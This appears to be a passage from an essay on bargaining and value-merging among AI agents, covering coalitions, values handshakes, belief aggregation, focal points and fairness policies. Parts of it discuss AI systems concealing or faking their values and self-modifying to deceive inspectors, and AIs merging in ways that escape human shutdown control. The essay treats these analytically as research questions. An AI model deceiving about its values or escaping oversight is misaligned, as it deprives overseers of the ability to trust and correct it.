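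Vohra and Ray derive the rule from versions of Nash's axioms and a new one called the expansion axiom. It applies when there are only two feasible outcomes and both are acceptable to every group. If the rule selects one of them, there must be some way to scale up each agent's payoffs, using the same factor for that agent in both outcomes, so that the rule still selects it. This already follows from scale invariance when groups have no alternatives of their own, and otherwise matters mainly for ties. Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak.

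They then ask which threats are credible. A group that leaves must also divide its gains, so they assume that it uses the same rule. In Treutlein's first example, agents 1 and 2 would therefore settle on (5, 5) if they left, even though other divisions are possible. A pair leaves only if both members gain, so giving one of them 5 is enough to keep the pair from leaving. The best outcome by Vohra and Ray's rule is then (5, 4, 3.67) or (4, 5, 3.67).

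Unlike the core, this gives agent 3 something, but it treats two identical agents differently. Tossing a coin between the two versions would not help, because before the toss agents 1 and 2 would each expect only 4.5, so both would prefer to leave and take 5 each.

When three agents divide a dollar by majority vote, the same reasoning gives two of them half each and the third nothing. A pair that left would also split the dollar equally, so neither winner has a reason to leave with the loser. Vohra and Ray prove that if agents can pay each other and the full group can produce at least as much as any division into smaller groups, their rule always has an efficient solution, even when the core is empty. This result assumes that what a group can achieve does not depend on how outsiders organise themselves. When it does depend on that, as in Treutlein's second example, Vohra and Ray find that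 groups may break away even though everyone could do better together.

They also call their rule a "pragmatic" ethic. When agents can pay each other, it makes total payoffs as equal as possible without making any group walk away. The Nash solution, by contrast, looks like a recommendation to set aside what people could get for themselves and divide the rest fairly.

### Can a group break away if its members may not exist?

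Treutlein assumes in his analysis of groups that everyone exists, and Vohra and Ray also start from a known set of agents. But Treutlein's theorem extends to a simple form of doubt about who exists. Suppose there is a fixed list of possible agents, and everyone knows what probability each assigns to the existence of the others. We can multiply the utility one agent would produce for another by the probability that the recipient assigns to the producer's existence. Utilities still add up, so the proof still works, and a stable outcome exists.

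Doubt can make breaking away less attractive. In Treutlein's second example, suppose agents 1 and 2 both exist, but each assigns probability q to the other's existence. If they both serve their shared goal, each expects 4 + 4q, compared with 5 from serving itself. They gain by leaving together only if q is above one quarter. Below that, nobody can improve on everyone serving themselves, so the core is no longer empty even if outsiders pursue their own aims. Agent 3 benefits from this doubt.

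Doubt about outsiders has the opposite effect. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have agreed that each will give up half a unit of utility for each of the others, raising that agent's utility by 1. Alice and Bob know that they both exist, but there is only a 25% chance that Carol does. If they leave her out, each saves half a unit for certain and loses an expected quarter of a unit, so both gain. A deal in which they give Carol less could still benefit all three.

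When a group's project needs every member, doubt about who exists gives agents a reason to prefer small groups to large ones. Suppose each agent exists with an independent probability of 90%. In a group of ten, an agent that knows it exists has only a 39% chance that the other nine do too. In a group of two, the chance that the other member exists is 90%. This effect disappears when utilities add up, because each member's contribution is then useful whoever else exists.

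Neither Treutlein nor Vohra and Ray provide a result for agents that can't list the possible members of a group or don't know what probabilities the others assign. Agents that can't communicate also can't announce that they are leaving. Each agent can only decide whose aims to serve, and it has to guess which group the others have chosen. Treutlein warns that if the full group isn't stable, finding the right smaller group is itself a difficult problem.

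## Can AI systems merge their values into one?

Agents in separate rooms have to guess whose aims the others are serving. AI systems that can meet may have more drastic options than making a deal and hoping everyone keeps it. They could build a single successor that pursues all their aims, and give it everything they own. Or each could keep running but replace its utility function with one they all share.

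### Trade, war or merger

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but keep losing money to managers and staff who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid this last problem by designing a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. They would only have to check the new AI while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

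Minds that can't merge in this way might still modify themselves so that each maximises the shared function. They would need someone they trust to check that everybody did so. Dai pointed out that the process might stop at two large groups, because nobody would be left to check the last merger.

Such a merger later became known as a *values handshake*. In his 2018 Slate Star Codex blog post *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might end with the loser destroying whatever it could. If both AIs can predict who would win, fighting is also pointless. Alexander suggests that if the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning, the two could rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips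 and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

A merged AI can also use resources better than two AIs that divide the territory. Suppose a tonne of matter in one galaxy makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, while a tonne in another galaxy makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If the AIs split each galaxy in half, one tonne from each galaxy yields a total of 1.5 paperclips and 1.5 thumbtacks. A successor that cares equally about both products would make only paperclips in the first galaxy and only thumbtacks in the second, so the same two tonnes would yield 2 of each.

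The AIs may not have to meet. In Slate Star Codex's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a newly built AI assumes that a stronger one already exists somewhere, and negotiates with a simulation of it. The simulated AI proposes that all such AIs agree to compromise, for example by adopting the average of their values. It then asks the new AI to spare any civilisation that might build another AI. The new AI objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage. The simulated one replies that if it comes to exist, it will destroy any AI that hasn't made this promise. A reader objected that an AI considering the promise already exists, so nothing it does can prevent its creation. Armstrong gives a similar reason for refusing deals from before an agent's existence.

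### Why the weights must match

Suppose Alice and Bob keep acting separately, and each maximises some weighted sum of both utility functions. As before, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice treats one unit of Bob's utility as worth one unit of hers, while Bob treats one unit of his as worth three of hers. Alice then spends 0.5 units of the resource on Bob and the rest on herself, while Bob spends 4.5 on himself and 0.5 on Alice. Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is 4. If both treated one unit of Bob's utility as worth two of Alice's, each would spend 2 units of the resource on Bob, and Alice's utility would be 11 while Bob's would still be 4.

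The different rates waste a unit because Bob is doing work for himself that Alice could do with less of the resource. At the margin, she needs one unit of the resource to produce a unit of utility for Bob, while he needs three. Both could gain if she did a little more for him and he did a little less for himself.

Treutlein proves this for any number of agents if each agent's utility is the sum of what everyone produces for it. Let Fᵢ be the set of utility combinations agent i can produce for the group. Agent i picks the contribution xᵢ from Fᵢ that scores highest by its own weights, and the outcome is the sum of these contributions.

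The first half of the theorem is that if all agents use the same positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. Since utilities add up, the group's weighted total is largest when each agent maximizes the weighted total of its own contribution. Any change that helped one agent without hurting another would raise the group's total above its maximum, which is impossible.

The second half states that if the frontiers are smooth and two agents use different weights, the outcome isn't Pareto optimal. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all of one agent's weights doesn't count as a difference. The proof works backwards from a Pareto optimal outcome:

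1. Because the feasible set is convex, there is a list of weights ν by which no feasible outcome scores higher than this one.
2. Each agent's contribution must also be its best by ν. Otherwise that agent could switch to a better one and raise the group's total.
3. A smooth frontier has only one slope at each point, so only one set of ratios between weights can make a given contribution the best.
4. Each agent's own weights also make its contribution the best, so they must have the same ratios as ν. Therefore all the agents' weights agree.

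Step 3 fails where a frontier has a corner, because a range of weights leads to the same point there, so agents whose weights differ slightly may lose nothing. A single successor meets the theorem's condition automatically, but AIs that stay separate have to install the same weights in every copy to meet it.

### From a bargain to weights

Neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's determines the weights. Treutlein recommends choosing an outcome first. If the frontier is smooth at that outcome, its slope determines the weights. For the Nash solution, these are Shapley's weights, which are inversely proportional to the gains. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, so one unit of Bob's utility should count as about 1.92 of Alice's. A successor with these weights will carry out the Nash deal by spending 1.85 units on Bob in each of the two places where it acts.

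But the right weights for one set of options can be wrong for another. Suppose that just after the merger, the successor finds that the resources in both places have doubled. It still spends 1.85 units on Bob in each place, because that amount depends only on the exchange rate. Alice's utility rises to 26.3, while Bob's stays at 3.84, which is less than the 4.47 he would have had with twice his original resources and no merger.

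Alice and Bob can protect themselves if they foresee the possibility. If both think there is a 50% chance of doubling, they can apply the Nash solution to their average utilities, which gives an exchange rate of 2.34. Bob then gets 4.68 in either case, more than he would have had alone. Alice gets 24.5 instead of 20 if the resources double, and 9.5 instead of 10 if they don't. A change that neither foresaw could still make one of them regret the merger, and by then there may be no separate Alice or Bob to renegotiate.

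### When a weighted sum can't share

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai found a case in which a weighted sum doesn't work (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if, for example, they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

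Suppose a successor would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal or a 94% chance of reaching the staple goal. If it gives the two utility functions equal weight, it will always make paperclips, and the staple AI will get nothing. If it gives staples slightly more weight, it will always make staples. If the weights make the two goals tie exactly, the smallest new consideration will decide which one it pursues.

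Compromise is difficult here because the frontier is flat. On a curved frontier, a small change in the weights moves the outcome slightly, so the parties can find weights that pick any compromise they want. On a flat stretch, one set of weights gives every point the same total, and any other weights lead to one end or the other. The successor also has no reason to toss a coin, for the same reason as Peitler's arbitrator with an indivisible item.

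The two AIs can solve this by tossing the coin *before* they build the successor. If it lands heads, they build one that wants paperclips, and if tails, one that wants staples. In the example, this gives them success probabilities of 47.5% and 47%. Dai took the case to show that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory. But either successor here would be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, because only the choice between them is random.

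Alexander's 60–40 mix has the same problem. If each AI's utility is proportional to how many of its preferred objects exist, and both objects are equally easy to make, a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 will make only paperclips. The same weights produce a 60–40 mix if each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share. Without diminishing returns, the AIs need either a treaty that divides the universe or a lottery that gives the paperclip AI a 60% chance of getting all of it.

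### Who would accept the lottery?

Dai assumed that each AI would want a nearly even chance, which makes sense if they are equally strong. Suppose instead that in a war, the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the staple AI a 30% chance, with a 10% chance that both would lose. The paperclip AI will refuse a fair coin flip because it would do better to fight. It will accept any lottery that gives it more than 60%, and the staple AI will accept any that gives it more than 30%. The Nash solution splits the remaining 10% equally, giving the paperclip AI 65% and the staple AI 35%. Dividing the chances in proportion to strength gives them about 67% and 33%, which both would also accept.

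Both lotteries reward military strength, so an AI that expects to merge has a reason to arm itself first, as it would before any other bargain involving threats. The lotteries also require the two sides to agree on each side's chance of winning. If each AI thinks it has a 60% chance of victory, no lottery can satisfy both.

Whichever AI loses the toss will want to back out, so before the toss the AIs have to give up control of their resources to a device that will hand the resources to the successor it selects.

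### When the AIs believe different things

In his first message, Dai suggested that the successor should average the two AIs' prior probabilities as well as their utility functions. His second message gives a counterexample in which two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. An attempt costs a dollar, which would otherwise be worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI alone expects 2.7 from trying its own guess, so it tries. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a probability of 45%, expects only 1.35 from trying either, and leaves the safe shut, so neither AI would agree to this merger.

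Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, worked out what a successor should do instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut a cake in half or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from the whole. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, so both prefer this to sharing. A robot that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, using the same weights whatever the colour, would not choose this policy.

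Their theorem covers any sequence of observations and actions. Let w₁ and w₂ be the starting weights, and let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that the two parties gave to what the machine has observed so far. The machine's policy is Pareto optimal, judged by each party's own beliefs beforehand, only if each action maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[u₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[u₂]

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each party's own beliefs, given the observations. So the machine uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that this party gave to what actually happened.

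The proof replaces the two parties with one imaginary gamble. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and with probability w₂, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. The expected value of any policy in this gamble is the weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect from it, so the best policy for the gamble is Pareto optimal for them. A machine facing the gamble would use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of whose world it is in, and this update is the change in the weights. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

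Desai and colleagues also tested such an agent on a small grid. One party wanted it to reach the first of two goals and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that each move had a 20% chance of going astray. When every move succeeded, the agent initially headed for the second goal but turned towards the first after eight moves. By then, the run of successes had a probability of only 0.17 under the second party's beliefs. In a world where moves could fail, the first move went astray. The first party had considered this impossible, so that party's weight fell to zero at once.

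### A bet about whether Carol exists

The same rule applies when the parties disagree about whether some other agent exists. Suppose two AIs build a successor with equal weights. The first thinks there is a 75% chance that a third agent, Carol, exists, and the second thinks the chance is 25%. They agree that the successor will certainly detect a particular signal if Carol exists, and that it has a 20% chance of detecting the signal by accident if she doesn't. The first AI therefore gives the signal a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.8, and the second gives it 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.4.

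| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the signal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Relative weight if the signal appears | 2 | 1 |
| Relative weight if it doesn't | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of Carol's existence after the signal | 94% | 63% |

Suppose the successor also has a resource to divide between the two AIs' aims, and each AI's utility is the square root of its share. If there is a signal, the weights are 2 to 1 and the first AI gets 80% of the resource. If there is no signal, the weights are 1 to 3 and it gets only 10%. Beforehand, the first AI expects a utility of 0.78 and the second expects 0.75, each according to its own beliefs. An equal split would give each 0.71.

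Carol has nothing to do with the resource. Her existence matters only because the AIs disagree about it and can therefore bet on it. They can't settle this bet if no signal from her can ever reach them, because then they have no observation to disagree about and the weights stay equal. But the successor still has to use both sets of beliefs. If a deal with Carol takes 1 unit and returns 3 if she exists, the expected return is 2.25 under the first AI's beliefs and 0.75 under the second's, so the deal is worth making for the first AI's aims but not for the second's.

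### Is the agreement spurious?

Economists had already noticed that people with different beliefs can agree for incompatible reasons. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when beliefs differ, and later traced the problem to what he called *spurious unanimity*. He returned to the objection in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015). An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the war is a good idea.

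The same objection applies to the arrangement for the robot and the cake. Sharing the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet always produces 30. Alice prefers the bet only if she thinks the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one third, so no single belief could lead both of them to accept it.

Several proposals therefore weaken the principle that a group should follow its members' unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply it only to choices that don't involve conflicting beliefs. The group should then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, using a weighted average of their probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count one option as better for everyone only if some shared belief could explain why they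 all prefer it. Billot and Qu, in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, restrict unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. However, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a related unanimity principle conflicts with respect for people's tastes even when everyone shares the same *set* of possible probabilities.

A defender of shifting weights can reply that a merger needs the consent of the merging AIs. The 2004 rule gives them the same successor that left Dai's safe shut, and both AIs refused that merger. An outside observer may be right that at least one of them is about to waste a dollar, but neither AI thinks it is the one. They could partly solve the problem by sharing their evidence before they set the weights, so that they bet only on their remaining disagreements.

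This reply is weaker when the parties act for other people. Desai and colleagues consider two nations that build a powerful AI together, as well as a couple that buys a household robot. If a government's forecasts prove wrong, its citizens lose influence over the AI, even though many may never have shared its beliefs. The losing side will also be tempted to leave the agreement. In the grid experiment, the second party's own estimate of its future reward stayed high until the agent turned away, and then fell sharply.

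### Do current AI systems have utilities to merge?

All these proposals assume that each AI has a utility function that someone can write down. Language models aren't built around one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models nevertheless choose as if they had one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order half the time. They then fitted a utility to each outcome and checked how well the utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting.

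For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of these choices, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the cases tested. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. This matters because a weighted sum of utilities makes sense only if the utilities also describe preferences over gambles.

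This is evidence that a language model can have values to merge. But the models in the study are much less capable than those of late 2026, and choosing between two sentences is much easier than running a factory or negotiating a treaty. A utility function that predicts 92% of such choices may also predict poorly in situations unlike the 500 descriptions, and a powerful successor would probably face such situations.

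AIs without explicit utility functions could still negotiate over the design of a successor and train it on examples of the compromises they want. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. But such a compromise is much less precise than an exchange rate of 1.92, so the parties would have to rely more on trust.

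### Hidden values

An AI can also lie about what it wants. Bob, for example, can raise his share of the cake by pretending to be indifferent to risk. This lie is more dangerous for him in a merger than in an ordinary trade, because the successor will keep maximising the function he claimed to have. Under that function, a coin toss for the whole cake is as good as an even split, but Bob's true utility is 0.5 for the toss and 0.71 for the split.

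Inspecting an AI's code or internal activity doesn't fully solve the problem. Alice might claim that she will be miserable without most of the cake, then modify herself to make this true before Bob inspects her. He could try to use records of her training to work out what she originally wanted. But if the two are equally intelligent, she can put as much effort into hiding her values as he can into finding them. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the fitted utilities of larger models from their internal activity, but they trained their predictor on the models' own answers. If a model had lied consistently, the predictor could have learned the false values.

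A more hopeful possibility is that AIs will learn to reveal their internal workings verifiably, each on condition that the other does the same. Each would then have a reason to give up its ability to deceive, because they could reach a better deal if neither could deceive the other.

### Checking the successor

Dai's argument for merging depends on the original AIs being able to check what they build. They could agree on a design for a new AI, build it at a site they both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. If either side cheats, the other can stop before it has given up everything.

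Part of the necessary technology already exists. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, some current processors can prove that they have loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. Anyone relying on this proof has to trust the company that designed and made the hardware. Two rival AIs might not both trust the same manufacturer, so they might have to build the chips together too.

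Even a perfect proof of this kind only shows *which* model is running. If the successor's utility function is readable code, the parties can check directly how it weights their values. If the successor is a neural network, they can confirm that it is the one they trained and still not know whether it will pursue the agreed compromise once they are gone. To know that, they would need to solve the problem human developers face in trying to make an AI share their aims, and solve it well enough to stake everything they have on the result.

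Human control over an AI may also prevent it from merging. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the successor would have to either accept human control or reject it. If merged AIs are more competitive, developers will have to choose between keeping this control and staying competitive. The same post doubts that laws would protect people in a world of merged AIs. Machines that share one utility function have no conflicts for laws to settle, which undercuts the economist Robin Hanson's hope that far more capable machines would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves.

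## How could agents that never communicate settle on the same solution?

AIs that merge can inspect their successor's weights before they hand anything over. But Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, each have to choose a rule and act on it without knowing the other's choice.

Agents that choose different solutions can both end up with nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob each write down a share of a cake, and they get what they wrote only if the two shares add up to no more than one cake. Alice follows the Nash solution and writes 0.667, while Bob follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and writes 0.382. Their requests total about 5% more cake than there is, so neither gets any.

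A mismatch does less harm when agents only divide their own resources. If Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5, the Nash solution has her spend 1.846 units on him, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has her spend 1.848. Bigger differences waste more. When Alice counted one unit of Bob's utility as worth one of hers and Bob counted it as worth three, they wasted a whole unit. With a curved frontier like this one, rough agreement is nearly as good as exact agreement. The loss in this example is a quarter of the square of the gap between their rates, so a gap of 0.1 wastes only 0.0025 units.

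### A rule that stands out

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each of these answers is a *focal point*, an option people pick because it stands out and they expect others to pick it for the same reason.

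Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a focal point for agents who never meet. Alice's choice of a rule is evidence about Bob's only if Bob is likely to think of the same rule, so the rule should be simple and rest on plausible axioms. "Make the product of the gains as large as possible" is a short instruction, and it follows from several sets of axioms and several models of haggling. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution needs extra axioms when there are more than two agents, and Treutlein finds them contrived. He reports that Google Scholar searches turn up more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution.

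The search results are weak evidence because they reflect what human economists have read, and Treutlein admits that Nash's fame and his 25-year head start may explain part of the difference. Grand Central Station, likewise, is focal only for people who know New York. The derivations are better evidence because anyone anywhere could repeat them, but most came from people who already knew which formula they wanted to reach.

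In 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described how two sides in a wage dispute make concessions, and Harsanyi later showed that Zeuthen's procedure leads to the Nash solution. So Nash's fame isn't the only reason to settle on maximizing the product of the two sides' gains. Zeuthen and Nash weren't fully independent, though, since both were human and had read some of the same economics.

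Simplicity alone doesn't favour the product either. Adding the gains is simpler than multiplying them, and so is making them equal. But both rules need a common unit of utility, which Alice and Bob can't agree on without talking. The best argument for the Nash solution as a focal point may therefore be that the simpler alternatives require more coordination. This argument doesn't rule out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which needs no common unit and is also easy to state.

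Alice and Bob also have to put the same numbers into the formula. Treutlein points out that the Nash solution changes continuously with the feasible set and the disagreement point, so small errors in estimating them change the result only slightly. But the choice of whether to count threats can make a large difference. In the earlier sabotage example, Alice gets either 11.3 or 12.4 depending on that choice. The agents therefore also need a focal answer about whether to count threats, and another about whether to weight each other by prior probability.

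### A price between utilities

Someone who had never heard of Nash could also reach his solution by thinking about prices. Suppose Alice wants apples and Bob wants oranges. Alice can produce 4 oranges by giving up 3 apples, and Bob can produce 4 apples by giving up 3 oranges. If both do so and trade, Alice gains one apple and Bob gains one orange. They can keep trading until the next exchange is no longer worth it at the going price.

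A price p says how many units of Bob's utility are worth one unit of Alice's. We can ask for a deal and a price that together meet two conditions:

- The books balance. Alice's gain x and Bob's gain y are worth the same at this price, so px = y.
- The deal is the most valuable one available. No other feasible pair of gains X and Y has a higher total value pX + Y.

Only the Nash solution meets both. The first condition makes the price y/x, and the total value of the deal is then 2y. By the second condition, any other feasible gains satisfy (y/x)X + Y ≤ 2y. Dividing by y gives

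X/x + Y/y ≤ 2

Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so XY ≤ xy, and no other deal has a larger product of gains.

These are the same as Shapley's two conditions, with the price as the ratio of his weights. People can arrive at them from either welfare economics or supply and demand, which makes it a little more likely that distant agents would too. However, the first condition already assumes a view about fairness. If it required Alice's gain to be worth twice Bob's, the same reasoning would lead to a weighted Nash solution that gives Alice twice Bob's weight. The price argument also takes the outcome without trade as given, so it can't help Alice and Bob agree on a disagreement point.

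### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Even if Alice is sure that Bob will follow the Nash solution, she still needs a reason to follow it herself. Game theorists usually test a plan by asking whether it is a *Nash equilibrium* (a different idea from the Nash solution), meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own action. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* applies this test to every possible type of agent, given what that type believes about the others. Treutlein shows that in his model, the only plan that passes is for every agent to serve only its own aims. Whatever the others do, an agent that helps them does worse by its own aims and gets nothing in return.

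The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a different test, for agents who treat their own choices as evidence. It starts from a probability distribution s over everyone's actions together, in which one agent's action may be correlated with another's. An agent judges its action a by the expected utility

EU(a) = Σ s(b | a) · u(a, b)

where s(b | a) is the probability that the others do b, given that this agent does a. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that has a positive probability has an expected utility at least as high as any alternative.

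The two programs described earlier each choose between giving their twin 3 and giving themselves 1. If there is a 99% chance that both give to their twin and a 1% chance that both give to themselves, a program that gives to its twin can expect 3 and one that gives to itself can expect 1, so giving to the twin is better. The same holds for any higher probability short of certainty. At full certainty, s(b | a) would be undefined for the action that never happens, so Spohn's definition treats certainty as the limit of such distributions. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Mutual selfishness is also one, because if the programs choose independently, each gets 1 more by giving to itself.

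Correlation isn't always enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In Treutlein's version of the dilemma, each agent is equally likely to be either of two types, and can produce 2 units of utility for each type or 3 for its own type alone. If there are two agents and their choices always match, each gets 4 units from cooperation but 4.5 on average from selfishness, because half the time the other agent has the same type and its 3 units benefit both. With ten other agents, each gets 22 from cooperation and 18 on average from selfishness, so cooperation can be an equilibrium.

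### Why this test can't choose a deal

Spohn proved for two players, and Treutlein for any number of players and types, that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it gives everyone at least as much as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium does. The proof constructs beliefs under which everyone almost certainly plays their part in the plan, but if Alice does anything else, she should expect the others to act as they do in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Against those actions, she can't get more than she does in that equilibrium, and the plan gives her at least that much, so she does best to play her part. The same is true of every other agent, and the chance of anyone departing from the plan can then shrink to zero.

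Results like this already existed for games that the same players repeat many times, where they can punish anyone who breaks a deal. Here nobody punishes Alice, but she believes that if she kept her resources, Bob would turn out to have kept his.

The theorem allows the Nash solution along with nearly every other outcome. With 10 and 5 units, it allows every efficient deal that benefits both Alice and Bob, including deals that give almost the whole benefit to one of them. It also allows the deal in which Alice gives half a unit and Bob gives one and a quarter, although both would do better under the Nash solution, and it allows no deal at all. If Alice and Bob each believe that only one particular split will get the other to cooperate, they have reason to choose that split, whatever it is.

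The concept shows that cooperation can be rational, but it doesn't determine which deal the agents choose. That depends on whatever makes one set of beliefs more natural than another. The concept also assumes that all agents hold the same beliefs about how their actions depend on each other. Treutlein calls this too restrictive unless something aligns those beliefs, such as repeated interaction or agents simulating one another.

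### Two halves that don't fit

Agents that agree on an outcome may still fail to reach it, because several combinations of actions can produce it and they may not choose the same one. In an example of Treutlein's, each of two agents can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, including pairs that harm one of them. Without a deal, both get 0. The Nash solution is (1, 1), and the agents can reach it in many ways.

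| Agent 1 produces | Agent 2 produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |

In the last row, each agent plays its part in a different plan for reaching the fair outcome, so Agent 2 ends up worse off than with no deal.

Agents can fail to coordinate when the combined frontier is flat. Treutlein proves that if the frontier is curved everywhere, only one contribution from each agent fits the chosen outcome, which is why Alice's gift of 1.85 units is uniquely determined. He also proves that when utilities add up across agents, mismatched contributions still produce a Pareto optimal result, though perhaps a very unfair one. When utilities don't add up, the result may not even be Pareto optimal. For example, if Alice and Bob both want one copy of a book to survive somewhere, each might leave the job to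 the other.

Treutlein doesn't expect the problem to arise often, because both agents' frontiers would need straight stretches with exactly the same slope. If it did arise, the symmetric plan in the first row would be an obvious focal point. That solution is less reassuring when the agents have different resources and abilities, since there may be no symmetric plan.

### When ideas of fairness differ

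Perhaps Alice and Bob don't need the same idea of fairness if each has a good policy for dealing with someone whose idea differs. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed such a policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets 12 if both always cooperate or 8 if neither ever does. One agent insists on defecting in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. If the second agent accepts because 9 is better than 8, everyone who can predict this will make the same demand.

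Refusing every unfair bargain would waste the gains whenever two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. If I think (12, 12) is fair and you think (11, 13) is, we might settle on (10, 11). You get 11, less than the 12 you would have had by my standard, so you gain nothing by adopting a self-serving one.

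Yudkowsky later stated the rule in terms of probabilities. Suppose Bob offers Alice part of $10, she thinks $5 is fair, and both get nothing if she refuses. If he offers $4, he keeps $6, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. His expected gain is then slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. If he offers $1 and keeps $9, she accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Alice still averages about $3.33 from offers of $4, whereas she would get nothing if she refused them all.

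The rule takes the fair division as given. Alice must also know how much Bob gains from each deal, but the unit doesn't matter because the probability depends only on the ratio of two of his gains.

In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested that each agent should get what the *other* considers its fair share. In the example above, this leads to (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). An agent can't raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness, because that only affects the other's payoff. But for the same reason, it loses nothing by lowering the other's payoff. Another participant objected that an agent that even slightly prefers to harm others would do so, while Yudkowsky's version gives such an agent a reason not to.

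### Without any offers

Agents in separate rooms have no offers to accept or refuse, but they can still apply part of the rule if they can predict each other. Under the Nash solution, Alice gives Bob 1.85 units and he gives her 3.15. Suppose she predicts that he will give only 2, because his idea of fairness favours him. If she still gave 1.85, his utility would be 4.37 instead of the fair 3.84. She can remove this advantage by giving him slightly less than 0.97 units. He then ends up just below 3.84, and she gets 11.03 instead of the fair 11.31. She doesn't need a lottery because she can adjust the size of her gift.

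This discourages Bob only if he predicts Alice's response. Agents that can simulate each other might be able to do that. But in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), agents rely on similarity and mostly don't know what any particular counterpart will do. Alice can choose a gift that suits the average Bob she expects, but she can't give less to the greedy Bobs than to the fair ones.

*Cooperative Oracles* generalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. In a similar proposal from the discussion of his post, both agents simultaneously state which bargains they would accept, and the best bargain acceptable to both takes effect. This still requires something to compare the two lists. If some agents will accept unfair terms, others are also tempted to demand them, so the penalty for greedy demands has to outweigh what agents gain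 by making them to those who accept.

### Do agents with different values decide alike?

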